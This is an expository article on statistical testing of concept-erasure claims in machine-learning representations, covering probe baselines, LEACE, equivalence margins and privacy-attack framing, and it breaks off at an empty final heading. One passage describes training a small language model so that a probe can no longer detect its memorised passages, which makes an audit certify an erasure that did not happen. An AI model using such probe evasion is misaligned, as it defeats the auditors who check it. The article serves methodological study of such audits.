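# Equivalence testing for claims that a concept can no longer be predicted after erasure

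## Why a chance-level probe score does not show that a concept is gone

Concept erasure methods edit a machine-learning model's internal representations so that nobody can predict a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender, from them. A representation is the list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that a model computes from an input on the way to its output. It tends to contain information the task doesn't need. For example, a model that predicts a person's occupation from a short professional biography will usually also encode the person's gender, and its predictions can then depend on gender. Erasing gender from the representation is one way to prevent this. Interpretability researchers, who study how models arrive at their outputs, also use erasure as an experiment, removing a concept to see how the model's behaviour changes.

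To test whether an attribute is present in a representation, researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the representation. They then score the probe on held-out records, which were not used in training. The chance baseline is the accuracy a predictor would get without using the representation. For example, if half the biographies in a dataset are about women, guessing gender by coin toss is right 50% of the time, so the baseline is 50%. Residual accuracy is the probe's held-out accuracy after erasure minus this baseline, in percentage points (pp). Researchers usually cite a residual accuracy near zero, or a probe "at chance", as evidence that the erasure worked.

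### Linear guardedness and LEACE

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) call an attribute linearly guarded when no linear classifier can predict it better than by guessing the majority class. (A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation with a threshold.) Their method trains a linear classifier, removes the direction it relies on, and repeats the process on what is left. They tested it on word vectors, which represent single words. Before the edit, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy, and after 35 rounds accuracy fell to 49.3%. But a small neural network trained on the same edited vectors still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy, so the 49.3% score did not show that gender was gone. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, since they had only set out to defeat linear classifiers.

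Researchers at EleutherAI and three other institutions later replaced the repeated deletions with a single formula. *LEACE* (2023) defines linear guardedness through losses rather than accuracy. It requires that, for every loss that is convex (bowl-shaped) in the prediction, such as the one logistic regression minimises, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. The paper proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean representation. Equal means are sufficient because a linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group's mean. If the women's and men's biographies have the same mean, they also have the same average prediction. With a convex loss, each group's average loss is at least the loss at that average prediction, so a constant predictor that always outputs it does at least as well.

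The eraser that follows, LEACE, makes the means equal while changing the representations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, and W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. P keeps only the part that covaries with the concept, which for a binary concept is a single direction, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts that part from x. When the researchers erased part-of-speech information from BERT, an early language model from Google, LEACE used 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of the older procedure used 360, and a classifier still beat the majority guess.

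*LEACE* also reports erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then training logistic regression classifiers to recover it. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gender classifiers fell to what the paper calls "random accuracy (perfect erasure)". Inferring perfect erasure from random accuracy needs an argument. The theorem applies to the distribution on which the means are equal, but researchers estimate those means from a sample. Guardedness therefore holds on the sample used to fit the eraser and does not automatically carry over to new data, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. On the fitting sample, a fully trained linear probe must give everyone the same score, so a chance result there is guaranteed and is no evidence about anyone else. Guardedness over a whole dataset also does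 not guarantee guardedness within its subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender can be linearly guarded across all professions and still be predictable among nurses.

So the score worth having comes from new records, and a score on new records comes with sampling error.

### Testing a score against chance

Suppose a researcher erases gender from a collection of biographies, trains a new probe and tests it on 200 held-out biographies, half of them about women. The probe gets 106 right, which is 53%, so its residual accuracy is 3 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance. The researcher then has to decide whether the probe is really doing better than chance.

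The ordinary significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the probe's true accuracy, the share it would get right over an unlimited supply of such biographies, is exactly 50%. The number of correct answers in 200 would then vary around 100 with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. A count of 106 is 0.85 standard deviations above 100. Counts at least that far from 100 in either direction would occur about 40% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.4. This is above 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance, so the researcher reports that the probe did not differ significantly from chance, and very often adds that the representation no longer contains gender.

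A high p-value does not show that erasure was perfect. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracies that a test at the 5% level would not reject, runs from about 46% to 60%. Testing the same 106 correct answers against 56%, a value inside that interval, instead of 50% again gives a p-value of about 0.4. If the first p-value were enough to accept perfect erasure, the second would be enough to accept that accuracy is still 6 percentage points above chance, and both cannot be true. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, the calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so the result cannot measure how likely that hypothesis is. A low p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but a high one only means that the data would be unsurprising if it were true, and they may be just as unsurprising if it were false.

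Researchers have long been warned not to treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, but many still do. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles that mentioned a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the finding as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% openly raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. Because these figures come from psychology, they don't estimate how often papers on erasure make the same mistake, but they do suggest that people with statistical training make it easily.

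This is serious for erasure because the test's result can change with the number of records. The table below keeps the probe's accuracy at 53% and varies only the size of the test set.

| Held-out biographies | Correct | Two-sided p | 95% interval for true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 | 0.55 | 43.2% to 62.8% |
| 200 | 106 | 0.40 | 46.1% to 59.9% |
| 1,000 | 530 | 0.06 | 49.9% to 56.1% |
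| 2,000 | 1,060 | 0.007 | 50.8% to 55.2% |
| 10,000 | 5,300 | below 0.0001 | 52.0% to 54.0% |

The first row of the table is the weakest evidence, but it looks the best for the eraser. Small test sets often fail to detect information that remains after erasure. Suppose the probe's true accuracy is 55%, which is 5 pp above chance. With 100 test records, the result will be "not significantly different from chance" more than four times in five. With 200 records this will happen about seven times in ten, with 1,000 about once in ten, and with 2,000 less than once in a hundred. If non-significance is accepted as proof of erasure, a researcher can therefore make an apparent success more likely by testing on fewer records.

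A very large test set produces the opposite mistake. If a probe gets 501,000 of 1,000,000 records right, p is about 0.046 and the result is significant, yet the probe beats chance by only 0.1 percentage points. Test sets can reach that size when each word or word fragment counts as a record. *LEACE*, for example, reports language-modelling results on a slice of about 4.2 million tokens. A probe scored on that many independent records would need to beat chance by only about 0.05 percentage points to be significant. Some excess is expected, because an eraser that equalises the class means of one sample will almost always leave slightly unequal means in the population. The hypothesis of exactly 50% accuracy is therefore nearly certain to be false, and a big enough test set will reject it. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, construct an example of the same problem with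 a reading app for schoolchildren. A gain of 0.30 standard deviations with 100 pupils per group and a gain of 0.03 with 10,000 per group both give p = 0.034, although the invented school district had decided beforehand that no gain under 0.2 was worth paying for.

A non-significant result from the ordinary test does carry some weight if the researcher plans a test set large enough to detect any leftover that would matter. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* allows that such a result, in a sufficiently powered study, can justify acting as if the null hypothesis were true. For the usual target of an 80% chance of detecting a 5 pp leftover, the researcher needs about 780 balanced records, and a probe with exactly that leftover will still pass as chance one time in five. Missing a leftover is the more harmful error for a claim of erasure, yet this plan limits it only to 20%, while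 limiting the less harmful error, calling a clean representation leaky, to 5%. Adding records lowers the 20% but also makes a trivial leftover more likely to count as a failure.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Equivalence testing makes successful erasure the claim that needs evidence. Before looking at the results, the researcher sets an equivalence margin, the largest residual accuracy to count as negligible, and justifies it by what someone could do with that much residual accuracy. The null hypothesis is that the residual accuracy is at least as large as the margin, and the researcher may claim successful erasure only after rejecting this hypothesis.

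In an equivalence test, the 106 correct answers out of 200 cannot support a claim that the leftover is smaller than 5 pp, or even 8 pp, because they are compatible with both. Shrinking the test set makes such a claim harder to support, since fewer records rule out less. The probe with 501,000 right out of a million passes easily with a margin of 1 pp. Its score is detectably different from chance, but the difference is negligible. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe this combination as typical of very small effects measured precisely in large samples.

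In the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, Lakens gives an example with made-up mood scores. Two groups differ by 0.32 points on a rating scale, and the researchers regard anything under half a point as too small to matter. With 15 people per group, the difference is not significant (p = 0.42), but the researchers also can't rule out a difference of half a point. With 200 per group and the same averages and spread, the difference is significant (p = 0.003), and they can narrowly rule out a difference of half a point (p = 0.048). If they had used only an ordinary significance test, they would have reported "no difference" in the small study and a difference in the large one, even though only the large study gave them grounds to call the difference negligible.

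Failing to reject the new null hypothesis does not show that gender survived. The test set may be too small to tell, in which case the report should say that the data are inconclusive. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends wording that, applied to the biographies, would say that the probe did not differ significantly from chance (p ≈ 0.4), but that the 95% interval, 46% to 60%, includes accuracies that could still be of practical importance. As Tomek and colleagues stress, ordinary statistical tests cannot show that a difference is exactly zero, so no test on a finite number of records can show that a concept is literally gone. A test can show only that the difference is smaller than the margin.

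Equivalence testing developed in drug regulation. Hodges and Lehmann had proposed in 1954 that statisticians test whether two means differ by less than the smallest difference of practical interest, but the problem became pressing with generic medicines. Schall and Endrenyi (2010), in *Bioequivalence*, trace the concern to reports in the early 1970s of poisoning by the heart drug digoxin. Tablets with the same dose delivered different amounts of the drug to the body, and one British company had unintentionally raised the amount by changing its manufacturing process. The maker of a generic therefore had to show similarity, and many statisticians adapted the ordinary test for a difference by requiring both a nonsignificant result at the 0.05 level and an estimated power of 0.80. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, compared this practice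 with a procedure that reverses the burden of proof, using one test to rule out too large a difference in one direction and a second test to rule it out in the other. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where Schuirmann worked as a statistician, recommended the reversed procedure in 1992. It required the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' average bioavailability, roughly how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream, to lie entirely between 80% and 125%. The agency still maintains guidance on such tests, most recently in FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026). Probing has no regulator and no agreed counterpart to the 80% and 125% limits, so people who claim erasure have to set their own.

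## Deciding what to measure and what counts as chance

Before setting a margin, a researcher has to decide which records to test the probe on, which score to compute, what value of that score counts as chance, and whether a score below chance matters. A careless choice in any of these can produce a chance-level result even though the representation still contains the concept.

### Which data

A fully trained linear probe gives everyone in LEACE's fitting data the same score, so its AUROC on that data must be exactly 0.5. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example, such as a woman's biography, gets a higher score than a random negative one. Ties count as half, and when all scores are equal, every pair is a tie. In an audit of hospital X-rays, He and colleagues got exactly 0.5 every time they trained and tested a linear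 probe on the data used to fit the eraser. On new patients, the better of a linear classifier and a small neural network reached 0.804.

Testing on new people does not help if the probe still learns from the eraser's data. Suppose women and men differ slightly, on average, in the population. The eraser has removed this difference from its own sample, so a linear probe trained on that sample learns to predict the same value for everyone and scores at chance, even on new people. A probe trained on other labelled records might find the difference.

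Fitting the eraser on all the records before splitting them causes a different error, which pushes scores below chance. LEACE equalises the class means over the whole collection, but not within each part. If women average slightly higher than men along some direction in the training records, they must average lower in the test records, so that the two differences cancel. With 80% of the records in training and the same share of women in both parts, the reversed difference in the test records is four times as large as the one the probe learned from. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found a similar error when they predicted people's gender from brain scans after using regression to remove the effect of brain size. Accuracy in some scenarios fell significantly below chance when they ran the regression on the whole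 dataset first, but the bias disappeared when they ran it separately within each round of training and testing.

He and colleagues avoid both errors by keeping the eraser's data, the probe's data and the test data apart. They divide patients into five groups and test on each in turn. Of the remaining patients, 80% go to the eraser and 20% to the probe, with a tenth of each share set aside for validation. With 20,000 patients, one round would be split as follows:

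| Part of the data | People | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Eraser, training | 11,520 | Fit the eraser and train classifiers for the permitted task |
| Eraser, validation | 1,280 | Choose settings for the task classifiers |
| Probe, training | 2,880 | Train probes for the erased concept |
| Probe, validation | 320 | Decide when to stop training and which probe to keep |
| Test | 4,000 | Score the chosen probe |

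All of a person's records go into the same part. Otherwise a probe could do well by recognising people it had seen before.

With this split, the small difference in class means that LEACE leaves in new data can lift a linear probe above chance. He and colleagues give a rough upper limit for this effect. If the original difference between the classes was large compared with the sampling error, a linear score aligned with what remains would have an AUROC of about

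Φ(√((d − 1) / (2np(1 − p))))

where d is the number of dimensions, n the number of records used to fit the eraser, p the share of positives and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With 768 dimensions and 11,520 balanced records, this is 0.64. Ten times as many records would bring it down to 0.55. A real probe should do worse, because it has to estimate the remaining direction from its own data.

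*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) argues for scoring probes on training data when testing erasers designed to defeat nonlinear probes. Its reasoning is that if a flexible neural network cannot even overfit its training records, the eraser must have made the two groups overlap. This is reasonable evidence, since a large network can usually memorise arbitrary labels as long as the records are distinct. But a network may also fail to overfit because it is too small or trained too briefly. Training accuracy also does not estimate how often someone would guess a new person's attribute correctly, so it cannot be compared with a margin on residual accuracy.

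### Which score

| Score | Value for an uninformative constant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of the larger class | Depends on one threshold and on the class balance |
| Balanced accuracy (the average of the two classes' accuracies) | 50% | Depends on one threshold |
| AUROC | 0.5 | Depends only on the order of the scores |
| Log loss | 0.693 for equal classes | Penalises overconfidence heavily |

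Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each person's estimated probability falls. Suppose a test set has 2,000 women and 2,000 men, and a probe's estimated probability of "woman" runs from 0.51 to 0.60, with most women near the top of that range and most men near the bottom. Every estimate is above 0.5, so the probe labels everyone a woman, which gives a residual accuracy of zero and a balanced accuracy of 50%. But a threshold of 0.55 would separate the groups well, and AUROC would be far above 0.5.

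The accuracy of a collapsed probe like this also looks perfectly precise. Suppose a test set has n people, with fixed, equal numbers of women and men, and a probe at chance labels a share q of each group as women. The number it labels correctly in each group has variance (n/2)q(1 − q), so the standard error of its accuracy is √(q(1 − q)/n). For 4,000 people, the standard error is 0.79 percentage points when q is 50%, 0.47 when q is 90% and 0.16 when q is 99%. When q is 100%, it is zero, and an equivalence test using it would pass the probe at any margin.

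Unequal classes make collapse more likely. Suppose a probe's scores follow two bell curves whose centres are 0.2 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.556. With equal classes, the best threshold classifies 54% of people correctly, 4 percentage points above chance. If 63% of people belong to one class, the score is very rarely low enough to make the rarer class the better guess. The best threshold is then only about 0.01 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the larger class, although the AUROC is still 0.556. To guard against this, a researcher can weight the classes equally in training, balance the test set, choose the threshold on the probe's validation records, and report q and AUROC alongside accuracy.

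AUROC can also be 0.5 when the scores still predict gender, for example when women's scores lie at both extremes and men's lie in the middle. Anyone could then pick out the women by looking for extreme scores.

Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. With two equally common classes, a constant prediction of 50% scores ln 2, or 0.6931. A probe that is right 52% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 52% scores 0.6923, which is barely better. A probe that is right 60% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99% scores 1.85, much worse than the constant, even though its accuracy is 10 percentage points above chance. A log loss no better than the baseline is therefore weak evidence of erasure unless the probabilities are well calibrated. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a related measure,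 description length, alongside accuracy. This is roughly the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, so it is shorter when the representations contain more information about the labels.

LEACE's guarantee covers convex losses such as log loss, but not accuracy or AUROC. Suppose that along one direction all the men are at 0, while 90% of the women are at 1 and 10% are at −9. Both groups average 0, so this direction is linearly guarded. But if the groups are the same size, a threshold at 0.5 has an accuracy of 95%, because 90% of the women and none of the men are above it. Logistic regression wouldn't find this threshold, because it minimises a convex loss and would predict the same probability for everyone.

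For a balanced concept, accuracy is a sensible main score because a margin in percentage points is the number of extra correct guesses per 100 people. An audit should count as failed if the AUROC is well above 0.5, even when accuracy is at chance.

### Which baseline

The usual baseline for accuracy is the larger class's share of the data, because always guessing that class achieves it. This share is often not 50%. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), it is 53.7% for gender in a set of biographies, and 50.1% and 63.1% for two Twitter datasets. After erasure, one neural-network probe scored 64.1% on the dataset with the 63.1% baseline. That is only 1 percentage point above the baseline, though it would look like a serious failure if compared with 50%.

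The majority baseline can also be too low if the records differ in ways unrelated to the concept. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested whether a language model's representations reveal which passages it has memorised. They trained a probe to tell memorised texts, such as standard software licences, from paraphrases. As a control, they ran the same procedure on two sets of paraphrases that the model had not memorised. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B, the control probe reached about 80% accuracy. A score of 80% on the main task would therefore be no evidence of memorisation in those layers, even though the classes were balanced and the majority baseline was 50%.

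A label that people are allowed to know may also reveal the concept. He et al. imagine a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Doctors treat pneumothorax with chest tubes, so the diagnosis alone is a strong clue. The study uses 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one.

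Someone who knows only the diagnosis can score each image 1 if it shows a pneumothorax and 0 if not. The AUROC of this score for tubes is

1/2 + (π₁ − π₀)/2

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares with pneumothorax among images with and without a tube. Here it comes to 0.886, the most anyone can achieve from the diagnosis alone. Accuracy would have missed this association completely. A tube appears in 39% of the images with pneumothorax and 1% of the others, so "no tube" is the best guess either way, and it is right 92.6% of the time with or without the diagnosis.

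The researchers used LEACE to erase tube status from the representations of RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. They then tried to recover it with logistic regression and a small neural network, keeping whichever did better on validation data. Erasure lowered this attack's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.804. Since this is below the label-only ceiling of 0.886, an auditor might conclude that the representations reveal nothing more about tube status than the diagnosis does.

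If the representations contained no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis, no attack could beat 0.886, so a higher score would prove a leak. A lower score doesn't rule out a leak, because erasure can spoil comparisons between patients with different diagnoses while leaving comparisons between patients with the same diagnosis largely intact. AUROC compares each image that has a tube with each image that doesn't. By the study's counts, only about 20% of these pairs share a diagnosis, so same-diagnosis comparisons have little influence on the overall AUROC.

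He and colleagues therefore gave the attacker the diagnosis as well and compared only images with the same diagnosis. Knowing the diagnosis cannot help with such comparisons, so chance is 0.5. The attack reached 0.870 before erasure and 0.771 after it, with a 95% interval from 0.744 to 0.797 for the latter, which exceeded the study's preset margin. With two other image models, it reached 0.671 and 0.648 after erasure. Part of the leak is outside LEACE's guarantee, since logistic regression alone reached only 0.606 on RAD-DINO. The evidence comes from one hospital and one pair of attributes, and each test group had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. Still, the interval is far enough from 0.5 that the leak is hard to dismiss.

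The baseline can also change which eraser looks better. The study tests a variant of LEACE that removes tube information separately among patients with and without pneumothorax. Over all patients, the attack recovers tube information better after the variant than after LEACE (AUROC 0.857 against 0.804). Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two erasers are nearly equal (0.767 and 0.771). A linear classifier also detects pneumothorax much better after the variant (0.865 against 0.731).

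Even after perfect erasure over a whole population, a representation can reveal the concept to someone who has other information. For example, a representation that records only whether two independent coin tosses matched reveals nothing about either toss by itself, but anyone who knows one toss can work out the other. The majority baseline is right for a claim that nobody can predict gender from the representation alone. A claim that the representation reveals nothing about gender beyond what a person's occupation reveals needs a test among people with the same occupation.

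### One side or two

If a probe gets 44% of a balanced test set right, reversing every answer gets 56% right. Whether the reversed probe would also work on new people depends on why the original score was low.

An erasure edit can overshoot. For example, it might push the women past the men along the direction used by a probe trained before the edit. That probe will then be wrong about most people, and reversing its predictions recovers the concept. *MANCE* (2026), which describes an erasure method, allows for such reversals by judging its results on the absolute distance from the majority baseline.

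Rupa and Andy report a more extreme case. They trained Pythia-70M, a small language model, to make memorised passages and their paraphrases look alike along the direction their probe uses. They then trained new probes, each on all the passages but one, and tested each probe on the passage left out. At the deepest layer, the new probes misclassified every left-out passage, so their accuracy was 0%, or 100% with the predictions reversed. A slightly different procedure gave an average accuracy of 10.7% over four training runs, or 89.3% reversed. Rupa and Andy conclude that an auditor who quoted the raw accuracy would certify an erasure that had not happened.

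Rupa and Andy's result may also be partly an error from fitting an eraser on test records, because they trained the suppression on the same pool they tested. A new probe learns from labelled examples which direction separates memorised passages from paraphrases. If that direction were still consistent, the probe should have classified the left-out passage correctly. It was wrong every time, which means that each passage differs in the opposite direction from the rest. This happens when training forces the average difference over the whole pool towards zero. Testing the reversed probe on passages outside the pool would help to settle whether this explains the result.

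Taking the better of a probe and its reverse raises the score expected by chance. In Rupa and Andy's simulations, an uninformative probe averages 65.6% after this correction with seven test passages, and 57.2% with thirty. They therefore compare corrected scores with scores from shuffled labels instead of with 50%. The best layer scored about 92.9% or higher in 5% of shuffles, so by that standard a score of 100% is remarkable but 89.3% is not. With 4,000 independent answers, the correction raises the chance score by only about 0.6 percentage points.

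Other below-chance scores come entirely from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) describes an example that Ron Kohavi published in 1995. In a dataset of 100 women and 100 men, each person is left out in turn, and the classifier guesses the majority class of the other 199. When a woman is left out, men are the majority, so it guesses "man", and the reverse happens when a man is left out, so its accuracy is 0%. Reversing the guesses gives 100%, but the reversed classifier would be useless on a new person because it works only by detecting whether a woman or a man is missing from the training data.

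Ordinary classifiers suffer from the same problem because their predictions tend towards the average training label. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, ran logistic regression on random data, leaving out one record at a time, and got an average AUROC of 0.23 instead of 0.5. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers were much less affected, at 0.48. The bias disappeared when they kept the class balance identical in every training set by also dropping a random record of the opposite class each time. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, show that cross-validated accuracy can also fall well below chance when samples are small and signals are weak. A researcher who suspects an artefact can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including fitting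 the eraser. If the scores are still below chance on average, the procedure is causing the artefact.

A one-sided test, which only has to rule out a residual accuracy above the margin, is enough if the researcher has already checked whether the probe's predictions need reversing. If the eraser, the probe and the test each have separate data, the researcher can check the probe on its validation records and reverse its predictions if it scores below chance there, before running it on the test set. The validation set has to be large enough for this. With 320 records, a probe whose true accuracy is 48% would still score 50% or more about one time in four, and the researcher would fail to reverse it.

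If the validation set is small, the probe predates the edit, or the test people come from a different population, the test should rule out large departures from chance in both directions. This makes the test only slightly stricter, because the lower limit of the margin matters only when a probe scores below chance. For scores above chance, the result depends on the upper limit anyway.

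## Setting the margin by what the leftover predictability allows

To justify an equivalence margin by its consequences, a researcher sets it just below the smallest effect size of interest. For erasure, this is the smallest residual accuracy that would give somebody a useful advantage or harm somebody. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example from road safety. Researchers compared the cost of training drivers aged 75 or older with the cost of accidents, and found that the training would be worthwhile if it cut collision risk by at least 25%. Someone testing such training could therefore treat a smaller reduction as too small to matter.

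### Who would use the leftover

A similar calculation for erasure has to assume a specific attacker, and He and colleagues describe one for their chest X-rays. A hospital releases erased representations to research sites. One site looks up which of its own patients had chest tubes, trains a probe on their representations, and uses it to guess which other patients in the release had one, all without access to the eraser. The hospital can then ask how many patients the site could try this on, how many images it would have of each, and what a correct guess would be worth.

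Suppose a data broker guesses people's gender from erased biographies, gaining $1 for each right guess and losing $1 for each wrong one. With equal numbers of women and men, tossing a coin earns nothing on average, while 52% accuracy earns 4 cents per person (52 cents minus 48 cents). If each biography costs 4 cents to obtain and process, the broker breaks even at 2 percentage points (pp) above chance, so a 2 pp margin is reasonable against this broker. In general, the break-even point above chance is c/(2s), where c is the cost per person and s is the amount at stake in each guess. With $10 at stake and the same cost, it falls to 0.2 pp.

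The harm to a person may be much greater than the attacker's profit, so profit alone is not enough to set the margin. The total harm also depends on the number of people. Across a million biographies, being 2 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss means 20,000 more correct guesses.

### Converting 52% into other units

A margin of 2 pp is hard to judge by itself, so it helps to convert it. Call the share of women that a probe labels as women its true-positive rate, and the share of men that it labels as women its false-positive rate. One minus the false-positive rate is the probe's accuracy on men, so at a balanced accuracy of 52%

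true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. Privacy researchers call this difference the attacker's advantage. *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (2024) describes advantage as how much likelier an attacker is to guess a secret with access to a model than without it, and applies the idea to guessing people's attributes as well as to guessing whose records were in the training data.

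Many pairs of rates give the same advantage. One probe might label 52% of women and 48% of men as women, and another 5% of women and 1% of men. In a balanced population, 83% of the people the second probe labels as women are women. But if the concept were an illness that 1% of people have, only 4.8% of the people flagged by a probe with the same rates would have it. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) criticises recent work on training-data attacks for overlooking this effect of a low starting probability.

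The baseline also changes what 2 pp means. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) measures leakage as the share of guessing errors that remains once the attacker has seen the data. A gain of 2 pp removes 4% of the errors when the baseline is 50%, but 20% when it is 90%. In the second case, the paper's results imply that the best attacker's balanced accuracy must be at least 60%. A 2 pp margin chosen for a balanced concept is therefore far too loose for a rare one.

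Information theory gives another conversion. If every prediction is equally uncertain, a probe with accuracy a on a balanced binary concept provides

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits per record. For a = 0.52 this is about 0.00115 bits, where knowing the answer outright would be worth 1 bit. For small leftovers, the number of bits grows with the square of the residual accuracy, which makes margins in bits easy to misjudge. A margin of 0.01 bits sounds strict, but it allows an accuracy of 55.9%.

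### Many records about one person

Someone who writes online may leave hundreds of posts, and an attacker can combine the guesses from all of them. Suppose a probe is right about 52% of posts and its errors are independent. If the attacker takes a majority vote over m posts by one person, with a coin toss to settle ties, the vote is right with probability of about

Φ(2δ√m)

where δ is the residual accuracy written as a fraction (0.02 here) and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For 100 posts this is Φ(0.4), or about 66%. For 1,000 posts it is about 90%. A leftover that is nearly useless on one post can therefore reveal most people's gender.

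Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this kind of accumulation in a related attack, which guesses whether a language model was trained on a given document. They took 7,814 pairs of similar documents and reran one stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with one randomly chosen document from each pair added to the data. They then compared the result with the official run, which used the same data without the additions. For documents the model had seen once, the comparison gave an AUROC of 0.767, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of the unseen documents, it caught only 3.8% of the seen ones. Pooling 20 documents raised the AUROC to 0.990. In practice, an attacker could not have a comparison model that matched this exactly, but one trained on the same data in a different order did nearly as well, at 0.987.

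The majority vote improves this fast only if the errors are independent. If a probe misclassifies a woman because of her general writing style, it may misclassify all 100 of her posts, and voting will not help. Errors in real data are probably partly correlated.

If the errors were independent, keeping per-person accuracy at or below 52% would require per-post accuracy of at most 50.25% when the attacker has 100 posts, and 50.08% when the attacker has 1,000. Applying the 2 pp margin directly to people is simpler and doesn't require assuming independence. The researcher combines all of a held-out person's records into one guess, as an attacker would, and counts how many people the probe gets right. Adding up the probe's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "woman" to that of "man") usually works better than counting votes, because it gives confident predictions more weight.

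### A few people exposed completely

A probe can also reach 52% accuracy by identifying the gender of 4% of people with certainty and guessing at random for everyone else, since 4% plus half of 96% is 52%. The average information is then 0.04 bits per record, about 35 times as much as when every guess is equally uncertain, but a 2 pp margin doesn't distinguish the two cases.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar comparison to argue against judging privacy by average accuracy. One attack is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses randomly about the rest, while another is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. They have the same balanced accuracy, but only the first can seriously harm anyone. The average can also exaggerate a threat. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack that guesses an image was in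 the training data if the model's loss on it is low. The attack reached 60% balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, but it was right about only 48% of the 1% of images it ranked as most likely to have been in the training data.

The difference matters most to an attacker who can choose when to act. Suppose the broker still gains $1 from a right guess but now loses $10 on a wrong one. A guess is worth making only when the broker is more than 91% sure. If the broker is 52% sure of every guess, the broker never acts. If the probe lets the broker be certain about 4% of people, the broker acts on those people and is always right. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends balanced accuracy when the two kinds of error are about equally harmful, and the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate when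 false positives are much more harmful.

| | Every guess equally uncertain | Certain about 4% of records, coin tosses for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one record | 52% | 52% |
| Attacker's advantage | 4 pp | 4 pp |
| Information per record | 0.00115 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Share of women flagged if 0.1% of men are flagged | 0.11% | 4.1% |
| Accuracy from 100 independent records of one person | 66% | 99% |

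The last row assumes that the revealing records are scattered at random among people. The chance that none of a person's 100 records is revealing is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that, when records are independent given the secret, each additional record multiplies one minus the attacker's advantage by at least a fixed factor, here 0.96. Accuracy after 100 records is therefore at most 99.2%, and the concentrated leak reaches this worst case. If the same 4% of people are exposed every time, extra records don't help the attacker, but those people have no protection.

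No sensible accuracy margin rules out concentrated leaks. Under a margin of δ, the probe could still classify a share 2δ of people with certainty, so limiting that share to one in a thousand would take a margin of 0.05 pp. It is better to keep the accuracy margin and add a second limit, for example that the probe may flag no more than 0.5% of women at a threshold that flags 0.1% of men. This limit needs a much larger test set than accuracy does, because 0.1% of 2,000 held-out men is two people.

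*Leak It* (2026) reports a real case of a misleading average. Sampling text from language models added almost nothing to a classifier that identified training documents without using the models. The best combination of one family of sampling scores raised the classifier's AUROC by 0.016, with a 95% interval that included zero. But sampling could still extract a small amount of training text word for word.

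Differential privacy would exclude the concentrated case because it limits how much more likely any output can be under one secret than under another. The ratio of the two probabilities cannot exceed e^ε, so a smaller ε makes the limit stricter. With ε = 0.08, a record could raise the probability that someone is a woman from 50% to at most 52%. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues show that a small average advantage does not guarantee any finite ε, because one fully revealing output breaks the limit.

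### Fractions of the original signal

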